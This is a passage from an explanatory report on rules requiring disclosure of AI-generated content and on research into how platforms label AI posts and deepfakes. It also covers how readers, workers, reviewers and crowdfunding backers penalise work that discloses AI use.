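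Academic venues address a smaller audience. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, told authors for its 2026 meeting to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. It warned that it could reject papers that failed to disclose significant use. Organisers see the form, while reviewers and, later, readers see the statement in the paper. As an example of such a statement, Rijsbosch and colleagues acknowledge using Claude and Gemini for minor text editing, and for help with coding, data collection, analysis and figures. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding site, requires disclosure on the project page, where backers decide whether to pay.

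| Rule | Who speaks | In what form | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | Provider of the AI tool | Machine-readable mark and a detection tool | Anyone who checks, with unlimited access for authorities, media and researchers |
| EU, deepfakes | Organisation or professional using the tool | Visible or audible label | Everyone exposed to the content |
| EU, public-interest text | Organisation or professional using the tool | Visible or audible label, unless the editorial exception applies | Readers |
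| China | AI service, uploader and platform | Hidden label, declaration and graded visible label | The platform first, then viewers |
| California | AI service, and large platforms from 2027 | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, and information shown by the platform | Anyone who checks, and platform users from 2027 |
| ICLR 2026 | Authors | Statement in the paper and on a form | Organisers, reviewers and readers |

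None of these rules requires the maker to report to a regulator. Authorities rely on marks, logs and complaints, so they have little evidence when a forger has removed the mark. The rules differ most over who should inform the ordinary viewer. China makes everyone in the chain responsible, while California puts the duty mainly on platforms. The EU relies on professional users of AI to disclose it, and otherwise hopes that platforms will.

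### What happened to 17 marked files

Rijsbosch and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026 to check whether that hope is justified. All four add some labels automatically and let creators label their own posts. X does not require creators to label their posts. The others require it mainly for realistic content, and Instagram's requirement covers video and audio but not still images.

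On 21 September, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Not every tool could make both, so they had 17 files. Using four public checking tools, they found a machine-readable sign of AI in 15 of them. They posted the files from an empty account with the standard settings and looked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the eight videos, which made 59 uploads in all. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61 per cent.

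| Platform | What creators must label | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic video and audio | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Realistic content that AI made or significantly edited | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | Nothing | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 | 82% |

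The last column comes from a much larger collection of posts in the same audit. It shows that Instagram, which caught the most test files, hides two in five of its labels from people scrolling through a feed.

Missing marks explain only a few of the failures. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, but TikTok labelled neither of the two files from OpenAI's tools, which both carried valid credentials. YouTube missed the OpenAI video and another with valid credentials from Grok, the AI tool built into X. These were easy cases because the researchers had not tried to hide anything.

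Files from two other tools, Kling AI and HappyHorse, carried a metadata tag beginning with "AIGC", which resembles the format that Chinese standards prescribe. The public C2PA checker returned an error for these files. Platforms labelled Kling's image and video in only one of seven uploads, so a mark that is good enough for one country may be of little use on platforms elsewhere. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four platforms labelled HappyHorse's video, which carried the same kind of tag.

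The researchers also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, to see whether the marks had survived. Most had not, and the exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can find, including the SynthID watermark. That result supports the code's two-layer approach. But a watermark holds so little information that an editor or investigator may learn little more from it than that AI was involved.

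Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that people downloaded. If someone saves a labelled video from Instagram and posts it on X, the label stays on Instagram, and the file may contain little that X can read. The person reposting it may not know it was ever labelled. A platform can therefore inform its own users properly while making it harder for the next platform and its users to identify AI content.

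The test used only 17 files, one account and one type of scene, so it cannot give a precise error rate for any platform, and the empty account might have affected the results. But it supports the conclusion that marks often fail to produce labels even when nobody has tampered with them. Nearly all the files already had marks, more than two months before existing generators had to comply with the marking rule. The main problem was therefore how platforms handled the marks, and Article 50 imposes no duty on them there.

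### Deepfakes in the feed

People who spread deceptive videos may remove the marks first, so a test with unaltered files is weak evidence of what users see. To study real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search each platform for 20 keywords at the end of August 2026. Fifteen keywords concerned subjects where a fake could do public harm, such as "war", "storm", "migrants" and "politician". The other five, including "deepfake" and "madewithai", concerned AI itself. They collected 150 posts per keyword on each platform. After removing duplicates, posts containing several images or videos, and posts from before late August 2023, they had 10,722 posts.

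They then drew a random sample of 500 posts for closer study, 125 from each platform, with 400 from the 15 subject keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. Three researchers judged the posts with a codebook based on the Commission's definition of a deepfake. They first asked whether anyone had generated or manipulated the picture beyond ordinary editing, and required clear visual evidence before saying yes. Then they asked whether it would appear authentic to a viewer with limited digital skills who watched it once at normal speed.

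All three researchers judged the first 50 posts, and pairs of them judged the rest. The pairs agreed on whether a post was a deepfake 84 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect. They settled disagreements by discussion. This level of agreement is respectable but not high for specialists working with detailed written instructions, and platform moderators would probably find these judgements harder.

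The sample contained 75 deepfakes, of which 43 came from the subject keywords. Only 14 of those 43, or 33 per cent, carried one of the platform's AI labels, whether added by the platform or the creator. With so few cases, this figure is imprecise. If the 43 were a random draw from similar posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 47 per cent, so most such deepfakes would be unlabelled even at the top of that range.

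The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The sample included fabricated war footage and many invented scenes with politicians. Some deepfakes were short segments inside longer compilations. A label on the whole post would not tell viewers which part to doubt, and the researchers found these mixed videos hard to classify.

Posts found through the AI keywords had much higher labelling rates. One likely reason is that people who write "madewithai" under a video don't want to hide it. Across all the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the sample, 58 per cent had either a platform label or a visible disclosure in the picture. On its own, that figure would make the platforms look better than they are, because it includes many posts whose makers were already open about using AI. The 33 per cent figure is more relevant to deception.

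Some of the disclosures inside pictures were weak too. Of the 31 posts that had one, 14 carried only the small Gemini symbol that Google's tool puts in a corner, and viewers would have to know what it meant.

The audit's 33 per cent is not the share of all deepfakes that platforms label, because keyword searches do not produce a representative sample of a platform's posts. The sample probably also misses the most convincing fakes, since the researchers counted only posts with clear visual signs of AI use. In five cases, the platform had labelled a post in which they could not identify AI use. It is hard to say whether missing the most convincing fakes makes the 33 per cent too high or too low. Expert forgers may be better at removing marks, which would make the true rate lower, but software can recognise a convincing fake with its mark intact as easily as a crude one.

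The researchers also set a low bar for what counts as a deepfake, because public posts reach people with little digital experience. A stricter reading of the Commission's definition would count fewer posts as deepfakes and possibly change the rate. They could also see only posts that were still online, so a platform that removed the most harmful fakes within hours would get no credit for it. Instagram's reports to the EU suggest that this matters, since 99.97 per cent of the decisions it reported about content tagged as synthetic media were to remove a post or make it less visible. The audit therefore measures how well platforms inform viewers about the posts they leave up, not how well they protect viewers overall.

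The study also doesn't show whether Article 50 works. The researchers collected the posts only weeks after the law took effect, many of the posts predated it, and personal users had no duty to label. The researchers say they did not assess legal compliance. Repeating the study in 2027, once old generators have complied and the watermark detectors work together, would provide more evidence about the law.

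### Whose labels are they?

Labelling seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several earlier audits, most of which found that no more than half of AI posts had labels and that creators had added most of those labels. In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics examined the top search results for common hashtags. About half of the AI posts it found on TikTok had a label, but less than a quarter of those on Instagram did. In a follow-up that August, it studied automated TikTok accounts that post AI content. Creators had labelled 30 per cent of the posts, and TikTok only 1 per cent.

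The test most like the 2026 uploads is a later one by the publication Indicator, which posted content from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's models on five platforms. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 14 per cent. Instagram's rate was 82 per cent in September 2026, but the two tests used different files and tools, so only part of the difference may be progress.

In the full set of 10,722 posts, newer uploads were more likely to have labels. That could reflect better detection, more honest creators or more AI content, and the researchers cannot separate the three. YouTube's labeling rate rose sharply for posts from the third quarter of 2026, soon after it introduced a new internal detection system in May. Because such a system can make mistakes, YouTube lets creators remove the labels it adds, unless the labels are based on more reliable signals. This protects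 a photographer whose real picture gets a false label, but it also lets someone who has stripped the marks from a fake remove its label.

Platforms still depend heavily on what creators tell them. On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added a label, creators had added about 40 per cent of them. When a file has no readable mark, the creator's disclosure may be the best evidence the platform has, and the creator has to decide whether to add a label that might reduce the audience.

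## How people judge work labelled as AI-made

Researchers estimate the effect of an AI label by showing the same work to some people with the label and to others without it. Suppose 200 people rate the travel agency's beach picture out of seven, and a computer randomly picks half of them to see "AI-generated" underneath. If those 100 people give the picture 4.6 on average and the other 100 give it 5, the label probably lowered its average rating by 0.4 points, since the groups differ only in the label and by chance. A fall in ratings, trust or spending caused by a label is called a disclosure penalty.

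Researchers often have to use false labels so that they can compare reactions to identical work. For *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Anthropic's Claude write two very short stories. They credited some copies to Claude and some to an invented human writer, J. Taylor, and left the author's name off the rest. The ratings for the J. Taylor copies show how readers judge the same text when they think a person wrote it.

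When an experiment compares an AI label with a human byline, the gap between them may include a bonus for the human as well as a penalty for the AI. A maker's usual alternative to disclosing is to say nothing, so a comparison with unlabelled work is closer to the real decision. Many experiments use the human byline, and their results apply best to makers whose audience would otherwise assume that a person did the work.

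### Lower ratings for the same text

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, at first found that disclosing AI use made no meaningful difference to how people rated a piece of writing. They kept testing until June 2024 and changed their minds. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* describes 16 preregistered experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, a summary from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

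The researchers then tried to remove the penalty by changing the narrator's point of view, giving the AI a human name and personality, and describing the writing as a collaboration, but nothing worked reliably. In one experiment they used prize-winning stories written by people, and readers marked those down too. The penalty was almost the same whether readers believed that AI had written the story or that a person had written it with AI.

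Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, also found that disclosure lowered ratings of essays and stories, but the drop depended on the type of help and was largest when AI had supplied new content. The two findings may be compatible, because someone who learns only that a writer "used an AI model" can easily imagine that the model did nearly everything.

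### Less trust in people who admit it

Much of the penalty for labelling work as AI-made falls on the maker rather than the work. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI, including supervisors, professors, analysts, artists and investment funds. In every experiment, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not.

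Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports findings from more than 5,000 participants in total. Students trusted a professor 16 per cent less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it.

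Trust still fell when the researchers tried milder disclosures, which said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also fell among people with favourable views of technology, though less steeply. A duty that everyone obeyed might still reduce the stigma, because disclosing would no longer make anyone stand out. Experiments in which people judge one discloser at a time can't test that.

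Trust suffered most when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. Long, Oyewole and colleagues measured how much worse such exposure can be in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. In December 2024, they showed 1,500 American adults four social media messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as melanoma and hearing loss. The messages were real, and as far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made them without AI.

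Some participants saw a badge and a caption disclosing that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw no disclosure. One group learned only after the last message that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

Early disclosure lowered the messages' credibility slightly, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale where the average was 6.12. But participants who learned of the AI use afterwards rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than those who had known from the start.

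People who saw the early disclosure also did slightly worse on a quiz about the messages. Long and colleagues describe this as learning 17 per cent less, but the 17 per cent is a fall in the odds of a right answer. With that fall, someone who would otherwise have scored 79 per cent, the study's average, would score about 76 per cent.

For a maker who cares only about trust, disclosing AI use is better than being found out but worse than staying silent and not being found out. The choice depends on how likely exposure is, which these experiments don't measure because the researchers revealed the AI use themselves.

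Workers seem to expect a penalty for using AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. Employees thought they would seem lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than from another source, and evaluators did see such employees that way. In a hiring task where participants had a financial reason to choose well, those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often. An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), summarises the main results.

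Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that evaluators judged AI users more harshly than people who turned to a colleague or to other software. An employee who asks a colleague for help also does less of the work alone, so the extra penalty must come from something about AI in particular.

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers review the same code. Reviewers who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

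*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* describes a similar pattern for family doctors. When 1,030 people judged invented advertisements, they found doctors who said they used AI less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. This gap probably combines a penalty for using AI with some reward for promising never to use it. The effect was stronger among younger participants, so it may not fade as a new generation grows up with AI.

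### Paying to cut an AI user's bonus

Giving somebody a low rating costs nothing, but Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would give up their own money to punish AI users. They first paid one group to count emojis in five crowded grids, with a bonus of 20 pence for each correct answer. Some of these workers could press a button to see an answer from Google's Gemini. The researchers used only grids that Gemini had counted correctly, so the button always gave the right answer.

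A second group of 491 people, recruited to be representative of the UK, then each received 40 pence and could spend any of it to destroy part of the £1 bonus of a worker who had got all five answers right. Every penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus, and nobody gained from the destruction. Each participant made 13 such decisions, one about a worker with no access to AI and 12 about workers who had used it for between zero and five tasks. Participants knew the worker's actual use in half of those 12 cases and only the worker's reported use in the other half. The researchers carried out one of the 13 decisions, chosen at random.

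| Tasks done with AI | Share of bonus destroyed, actual use known | Share of bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants destroyed 9.8 per cent of the bonus even when the worker had no access to AI, so some were willing to destroy a stranger's money regardless of AI use. When the worker relied fully on AI, they destroyed an average of 36 per cent, which is 26 percentage points more. Half of the participants destroyed 20 per cent or less of a fully reliant worker's bonus, but a harsher minority raised the average.

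Participants also punished workers who claimed not to have used AI more than workers who they knew had not used it. Niszczota and Grützner think participants suspected these workers of lying. The gap was less than two pence in the pound, and workers who claimed no use were not punished significantly more than workers who had no access to AI. The design may also have encouraged suspicion, because workers had to report a number and participants saw claims of zero alongside admissions of heavy use.

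A worker who admitted using AI for every task lost slightly less than one whose full use was visible, but would have lost far less by lying. Admitting full use cost 32 pence in the pound and claiming none cost under 12, so lying saved about 21 pence despite the suspicion it attracted.

Emoji counting is an unusual task, and some of these workers were earning money for effort they had not made. The experiment is good evidence that people will pay to enforce a rule about fair reward, but weaker evidence about how they judge AI use by a novelist or a travel agency, whose customers do not pay by the hour.

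### Where the penalty shrinks or disappears

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether news organisations lose readers by publishing AI images. They had 2,870 UK adults read the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. The article came with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line naming the image's source. Readers then chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter.

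Between 36.5 and 39.3 per cent of each of the four groups signed up, and the differences were not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about eight percentage points, but not a smaller one.

The label may have had little effect because it convinced few additional readers that the image was AI-generated. Afterwards, 46 per cent of those who had seen the AI image without a label thought it was AI-generated, compared with 52 per cent of those who had seen it with one. Readers who thought their image was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the real photograph. If a label convinces six more readers in a hundred, and each becomes ten points less likely to sign up, overall sign-ups fall by 0.6 points, which is too small a drop for the experiment to have detected.

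The ten-point gap may not be entirely due to the image either. The researchers could randomise which picture readers saw but not whether they believed it was AI-generated, and readers who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its pictures. In an analysis that used only the change in belief caused by the labels, believing that the image was AI-generated lowered readers' opinion of the site, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to show whether the belief affected them.

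The persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is better evidence that a label can have no effect, because 92 per cent of those who saw a label naming an author believed it. The AI label left the messages as persuasive as before and made no significant difference to how accurate people thought they were or whether they intended to share them. This held across political parties, ages and levels of education. However, the label credited "an expert AI model", which may have made the AI sound more authoritative than "made with AI" would.

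Todasco and Cesare's result for fiction is less clear. Among 254 American participants, the average rating out of seven was 4.72 for stories credited to J. Taylor, 4.52 for those credited to Claude and 4.37 for those with no author. The unlabelled stories rated lowest, so a maker would have lost nothing by disclosing AI use. But none of the differences was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect a penalty as modest as the one Raj and colleagues found. Todasco and Cesare also left out 43 of their original 300 participants who could not remember which author line they had seen, so people can miss even a label placed directly above a short text.

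How much AI helped often matters more than whether it was used. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from a man called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, used AI to refine his thoughts, or left the writing entirely to AI.

Participants rated JT's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of seven when he had written the social media post alone, 4.80 when he had AI help and 4.15 when AI had written all of it. For the work email, the ratings were 5.53, 5.38 and 4.11, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. People seem less accepting of AI help with a personal post than with an office email, though the wording of the messages also differed.

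In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod and colleagues varied how much AI had done and how much detail news readers received about its use. Only some of the disclosures lowered trust. About two-thirds of the participants preferred the detailed version, so a publisher that chose its disclosure only to protect trust might not give readers the one they want.

Experts can respond well to disclosure. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning specialists to rate three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one generated by a language model, and one edited by a language model. Specialists who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they most often chose the edited version. These readers probably use such tools themselves and could judge the text on its merits.

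AI reviewers make a similar distinction between AI that assists authors and AI that replaces them. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) studied the AI models that conferences increasingly use to help assess papers. They took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027, which requires every paper to include a section on AI use, and changed only that section. One version said that the authors had used no AI. Others said that AI had helped with writing, code or research, that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors checked each step, or that AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews.

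Stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's ratings, though the results don't rule out a penalty of up to 0.21 points out of ten. The statement about an AI agent significantly lowered the ratings of three of the six reviewers, by between 0.11 and 0.48 points on average. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said AI had done everything, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

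Even a small fall in score can matter near the acceptance cut-off. The researchers simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4 per cent of papers, as ICLR did in 2026, and had one accepted author at a time disclose using an agent. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than after a second review without disclosure. Real conferences use several reviewers per paper, so the effect there would probably be smaller.

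The reviewers may have been reacting both to how much the AI did and to whether anyone took responsibility for the content. Of the disclosures of AI use, the statement that AI had done everything was the only one in which nobody did.

### What people are penalising

The most obvious explanation is that people expect AI work to be worse. This makes sense when readers can't check quality, as with health advice, and it would explain why people found real CDC messages less believable with an AI label. Leysen and colleagues and Long and colleagues both describe an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that people doubted headlines labelled "AI-generated" mainly because they assumed AI had done everything. The doubt disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part.

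However, a brief change of wording isn't enough. The CDC messages lost as much credibility when labelled "edited by AI" as when labelled "generated by AI". People may need a proper explanation, which is hard to fit into a social media post.

Lower expectations of quality can't explain the whole penalty, because participants in the emoji experiment knew that every worker whose bonus was at stake had given five correct answers. Labels also don't always lower people's estimate of quality. In an experiment reported by The Debrief, 433 people rated health and science posts on a five-point scale. A label stating that AI had generated the post made true posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible.

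Some people may penalise AI work because less effort went into it. Todasco and Cesare asked readers to guess how long the author had spent on the story. The typical guess was 148 minutes when the story was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes when it was unlabelled and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. Yet ratings hardly differed between the J. Taylor and Claude versions, so people don't necessarily like something less because they believe it took little effort. Effort seems to matter most when someone is being paid for it or judged on it, as with the emoji workers and the employees in the experiments by Reif and colleagues.

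A work seems authentic when it appears to come from somebody who means it, so a reader may find a poem about grief hollow if nobody grieved. In each experiment where Raj and colleagues measured perceived authenticity, the AI label had no further effect on ratings once they compared readers who found the text equally authentic. This is the best evidence for any single explanation of why the label lowers readers' ratings of fiction. But readers judged the story and its authenticity in the same sitting, so some may have disliked the label and rated the story lower on everything, including authenticity.

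In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice written by ChatGPT. Those who knew its source rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than did those who thought another online worker had written it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research by Scott Claessens, Pierce Veitch and Jim Everett, who found that people were judged more harshly for using AI for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising a schedule. Everett argues that using AI for a social task can make you seem to care less about what the task represents.

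Schilke and Reimann favour the explanation that people trust AI users less because using AI seems illegitimate, meaning improper for someone in their role. Several of their experiments support this, and the effect goes beyond a general dislike of algorithms. But legitimacy may not be a separate cause. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI makes the work look less legitimate. If so, using AI could seem improper because the work lacks effort or authenticity.

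In the CDC experiment, participants in the early and late groups saw equally good messages and believed that AI had generated them, but the agency had told one group about the AI use and tried to hide it from the other. Doubts about quality or effort should have been the same in both groups, so the extra half-point loss of trust was probably a response to the concealment itself.

### Bias or preference?

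Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who marks down a paper for its disclosure alone is biased. The papers in their experiment were identical except for the disclosure, and the reviewers could read the methods and results. Anyone who doubts experiments that an AI agent ran should examine the code and data. Many conferences already hide authors' names so that reviewers don't favor a famous professor's paper, and a reviewer would not deduct points because a master's student collected the data. Leysen and colleagues have some stake in the argument, since they disclose that Claude wrote their code and drafted their text.

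Their argument works best where readers can check the work. A patient can't rerun the trials behind a health leaflet, so knowing who wrote it is useful evidence. Someone who has often seen chatbots make mistakes may reasonably trust an AI-drafted leaflet less until a doctor vouches for it. But trust should depend on the actual risk of error, and the experiments suggest that it often doesn't. AI labels made accurate messages less credible and some false posts more credible. The larger penalty for women and older engineers is even harder to defend, because the code was identical.

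Whether it is fair to rate someone as less competent for using AI depends on the job. Good code written with AI is weaker evidence of what an engineer can do alone, so a lower rating could be fair when the job requires working without AI. If the job allows AI, a lower rating penalises a skill that the company wants.

The case for respecting the lower ratings people give work labelled as AI-made is strongest when they are judging something other than accuracy or competence. Readers who enjoy a story less after learning that AI wrote it aren't making a mistake, as they may have wanted to spend time with another person's imagination. Part of the value of an apology or a letter of condolence is that somebody took the trouble to write it. Hiding AI use in these cases gives people something they did not choose, rather than protecting them from a prejudice.

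The two interpretations lead to different remedies, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what would change a person's mind. If patients trust an AI-drafted leaflet again once they learn that a doctor checked every line, they were worried about accuracy, and the hospital should tell them about the check. If listeners still don't want an AI song after hearing how good it is, the musician should label it and accept that those listeners will go elsewhere. Altay and Gilardi came close to such a test by explaining AI's limited role, but most experiments only record that ratings fell.

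People don't always know how they will react to a disclosure. The participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.4 out of 7. They also predicted that a disclosure would barely change their own opinion of a text, which was about right for the work email but wrong for the social media post. Some of them probably applied a penalty they would not endorse if somebody pointed it out.

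A single percentage therefore mixes mistaken assumptions with reasonable preferences, and the proportions will differ between a health message and a song. The maker's immediate incentive is the same either way, because an unfair penalty hurts them as much as a fair one. A musician who thinks the public is prejudiced may feel entitled not to disclose AI use. But silence would also deceive listeners who want to pay human musicians, and the musician can't tell from a falling rating which listeners those are.

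## What compulsory disclosure did to funding and sales

Kickstarter offers evidence of how people spend their own money when creators must disclose AI use. A creator, such as a board-game designer, describes a planned product and sets a funding goal. Backers pledge money, usually in return for a copy, and the creator receives it only if the pledges reach the goal.

Kickstarter's *Introducing Our AI Policy* (2023) applied to projects submitted from 29 August 2023. Creators who used AI to produce images, text or other output had to explain which parts AI would make and which would be wholly original. Their answers appeared in a public "Use of AI" section on the project page. Kickstarter could suspend a project if its creator didn't disclose AI use properly.

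Besides adding a notice, Kickstarter reviewed projects that declared AI use and required creators to say whether the owners of any works used to produce the AI output had consented. It also warned that it would probably reject projects building AI tools if their data sources had no way of handling consent. Some AI projects therefore probably never reached backers.

Kickstarter's current rule is stricter. *Can I use AI-generated content in my project?* bars projects in which AI does most of the creative work, even if the creator discloses it. A creator who discloses heavy AI use now risks rejection as well as lower pledges.

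### Measuring the effect of the rule

In a method called difference-in-differences, researchers measure how funding changed for AI projects and for other projects over the same period, and attribute the difference between the two changes to the rule. Comparing AI projects before and after the rule would not be enough to show its effect, because crowdfunding in general might have had a bad year.

Suppose AI projects typically raised $5,000 before the rule and $2,700 after it, while other projects went from $4,000 to $3,600, a fall of 10 per cent. If the AI projects' funding had also fallen 10 per cent, they would have raised $4,500, so $2,700 is 40 per cent less than expected.

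These dollar amounts are hypothetical, but the proportions match a real result. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 Kickstarter projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, adjusting for features such as the funding goal, the category and the creator's earlier successes. AI-related projects raised about 25 per cent more than other projects before the rule and about 25 per cent less afterwards, a relative fall of 39.8 per cent. The number of backers fell by 23.9 per cent, and the chance of reaching the goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

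The method assumes that the two groups would have continued to move together without the rule. Nobody can observe that, but Wang and Liang found no significant divergence in the year before the rule. The result also held when they left out projects already running when the rule began.

Kickstarter had no "Use of AI" section before August 2023, so the researchers used keywords to identify AI projects in both periods. Their 132 keywords included 75 established technical terms such as "machine learning", 27 expressions that Kickstarter creators used, and 30 names of AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A project counted as AI-related if its title or description contained any of these keywords.

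The keywords matched 1,185 of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use, but they also matched many that did not. About 15 per cent of all projects matched, while only 6 per cent of those ending after the rule disclosed AI use. Some of the others may have mentioned AI only in passing, and "Gemini" could have matched a zodiac-themed deck of cards. The 39.8 per cent is therefore an average that includes many projects with no disclosure for backers to react to.

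To better isolate the effect of disclosure, Wang and Liang matched both disclosing and non-disclosing projects with similar ones from before the rule. In this sample of 4,880 projects, funds fell by about 63 per cent and backers by about 47 per cent relative to the comparison group. But the earlier projects may not have used AI, so these larger figures combine the effect of disclosing AI use with any effect of using it.

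### Specific wording and heavy use

Creators described their AI use in their own words, so the researchers could compare different kinds of disclosure. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to score how clearly each disclosure explained the use of AI and how personal and honest it sounded. They also used it to classify AI's role as central to the work or only supporting it. A separate program measured how positive the language was.

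Among projects that disclosed AI use, those with more specific explanations raised about twice as much as those with vaguer ones, other things being equal. A specific disclosure might read "AI drew the background textures and our illustrator painted every character", and a vague one "we use AI to enhance our creative process". Projects whose disclosures sounded more authentic had a similar advantage. Projects in which AI did most of the work raised about 55 per cent less than those with lighter use, and projects whose disclosures had a very positive tone raised about 40 per cent less than those with more restrained ones.

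The evidence is stronger for specificity than for authenticity. When Wang and Liang had Claude Sonnet 4 score the disclosures instead, the advantage of specific wording grew, but that of sounding authentic shrank to about 36 per cent and was only marginally significant.

A creator who writes a clear disclosure may also be better at planning a project, so the wording may not have caused the difference. The researchers therefore ran four experiments, one for each feature. They used ChatGPT to write opposite versions of real Kickstarter disclosures, for example by making a specific disclosure vague. About 40 Americans read each version and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

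| Feature of the disclosure | Willingness to pledge when high | Willingness to pledge when low |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Specific detail | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Authenticity | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Very positive tone | 3.2 | 4.6 |

People who read about heavy AI involvement thought the creator was less competent, which explained most of the drop in their willingness to pledge. Very positive disclosures made people suspect "AI washing", or exaggerating what AI contributes, which made the creator seem less competent to them.

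The experiments were small and involved no real money. The results in the table exclude 52 of the 318 participants, who had not perceived the intended feature, though including them made little difference. More importantly, every participant saw some kind of disclosure, so the experiments can't show what a creator loses by disclosing AI use compared with not disclosing it. They are still good evidence that wording matters once a creator discloses.

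### Other studies of the Kickstarter rule

*From human hands to machine minds* covers 10,682 American projects from the year after the rule, of which 701 had a "Use of AI" section. Those 701 raised 67 per cent less than the others and had 49 per cent fewer backers. When the researchers reweighted the other projects to match the AI projects on features such as the goal and the creator's experience, the gaps fell to about 53 and 38 per cent. Part of each original gap therefore came from the kinds of project that disclose AI use, and unmeasured differences, such as the quality of the artwork, might explain more of it.

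The penalty was smaller in states where more high schools teach computer science and in states that voted Democratic in 2020. It was larger for projects with hard-to-read descriptions. The researchers also blame exaggerated language in the descriptions of AI projects, but their estimates imply that it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the funding gap.

Singhal, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Will Your AI Turn Backers Away?*, analysed more than 63,000 projects launched between 2022 and 2024. Disclosure lowered the chance of success, mainly because fewer people backed the projects rather than because creators changed their goals. Like the American study, they found that the penalty is smaller for projects with readable descriptions and larger for technology projects.

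The studies are less consistent on style. Singhal and colleagues found a smaller penalty when the project description was more subjective, whereas Wang and Liang found a larger one when the disclosure was very positive. Both results could be right, since a subjective description need not be very positive, and the researchers analysed different parts of the page.

*The Transparency Penalty Unraveled* (Bai, Yao and Xu, 2026), a study of 41,073 projects, found that creators who disclosed AI-made images lost less funding than those who disclosed AI-made text. The difference was larger when AI helped make the final product than when it helped make marketing material. One possible reason is that backers of a novel are paying for the text, while the illustrations are an extra. But creators who use AI for text probably run different kinds of projects from those who use it for images, so the finding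 doesn't show that a novelist could win back the lost funding by switching from AI text to AI images.

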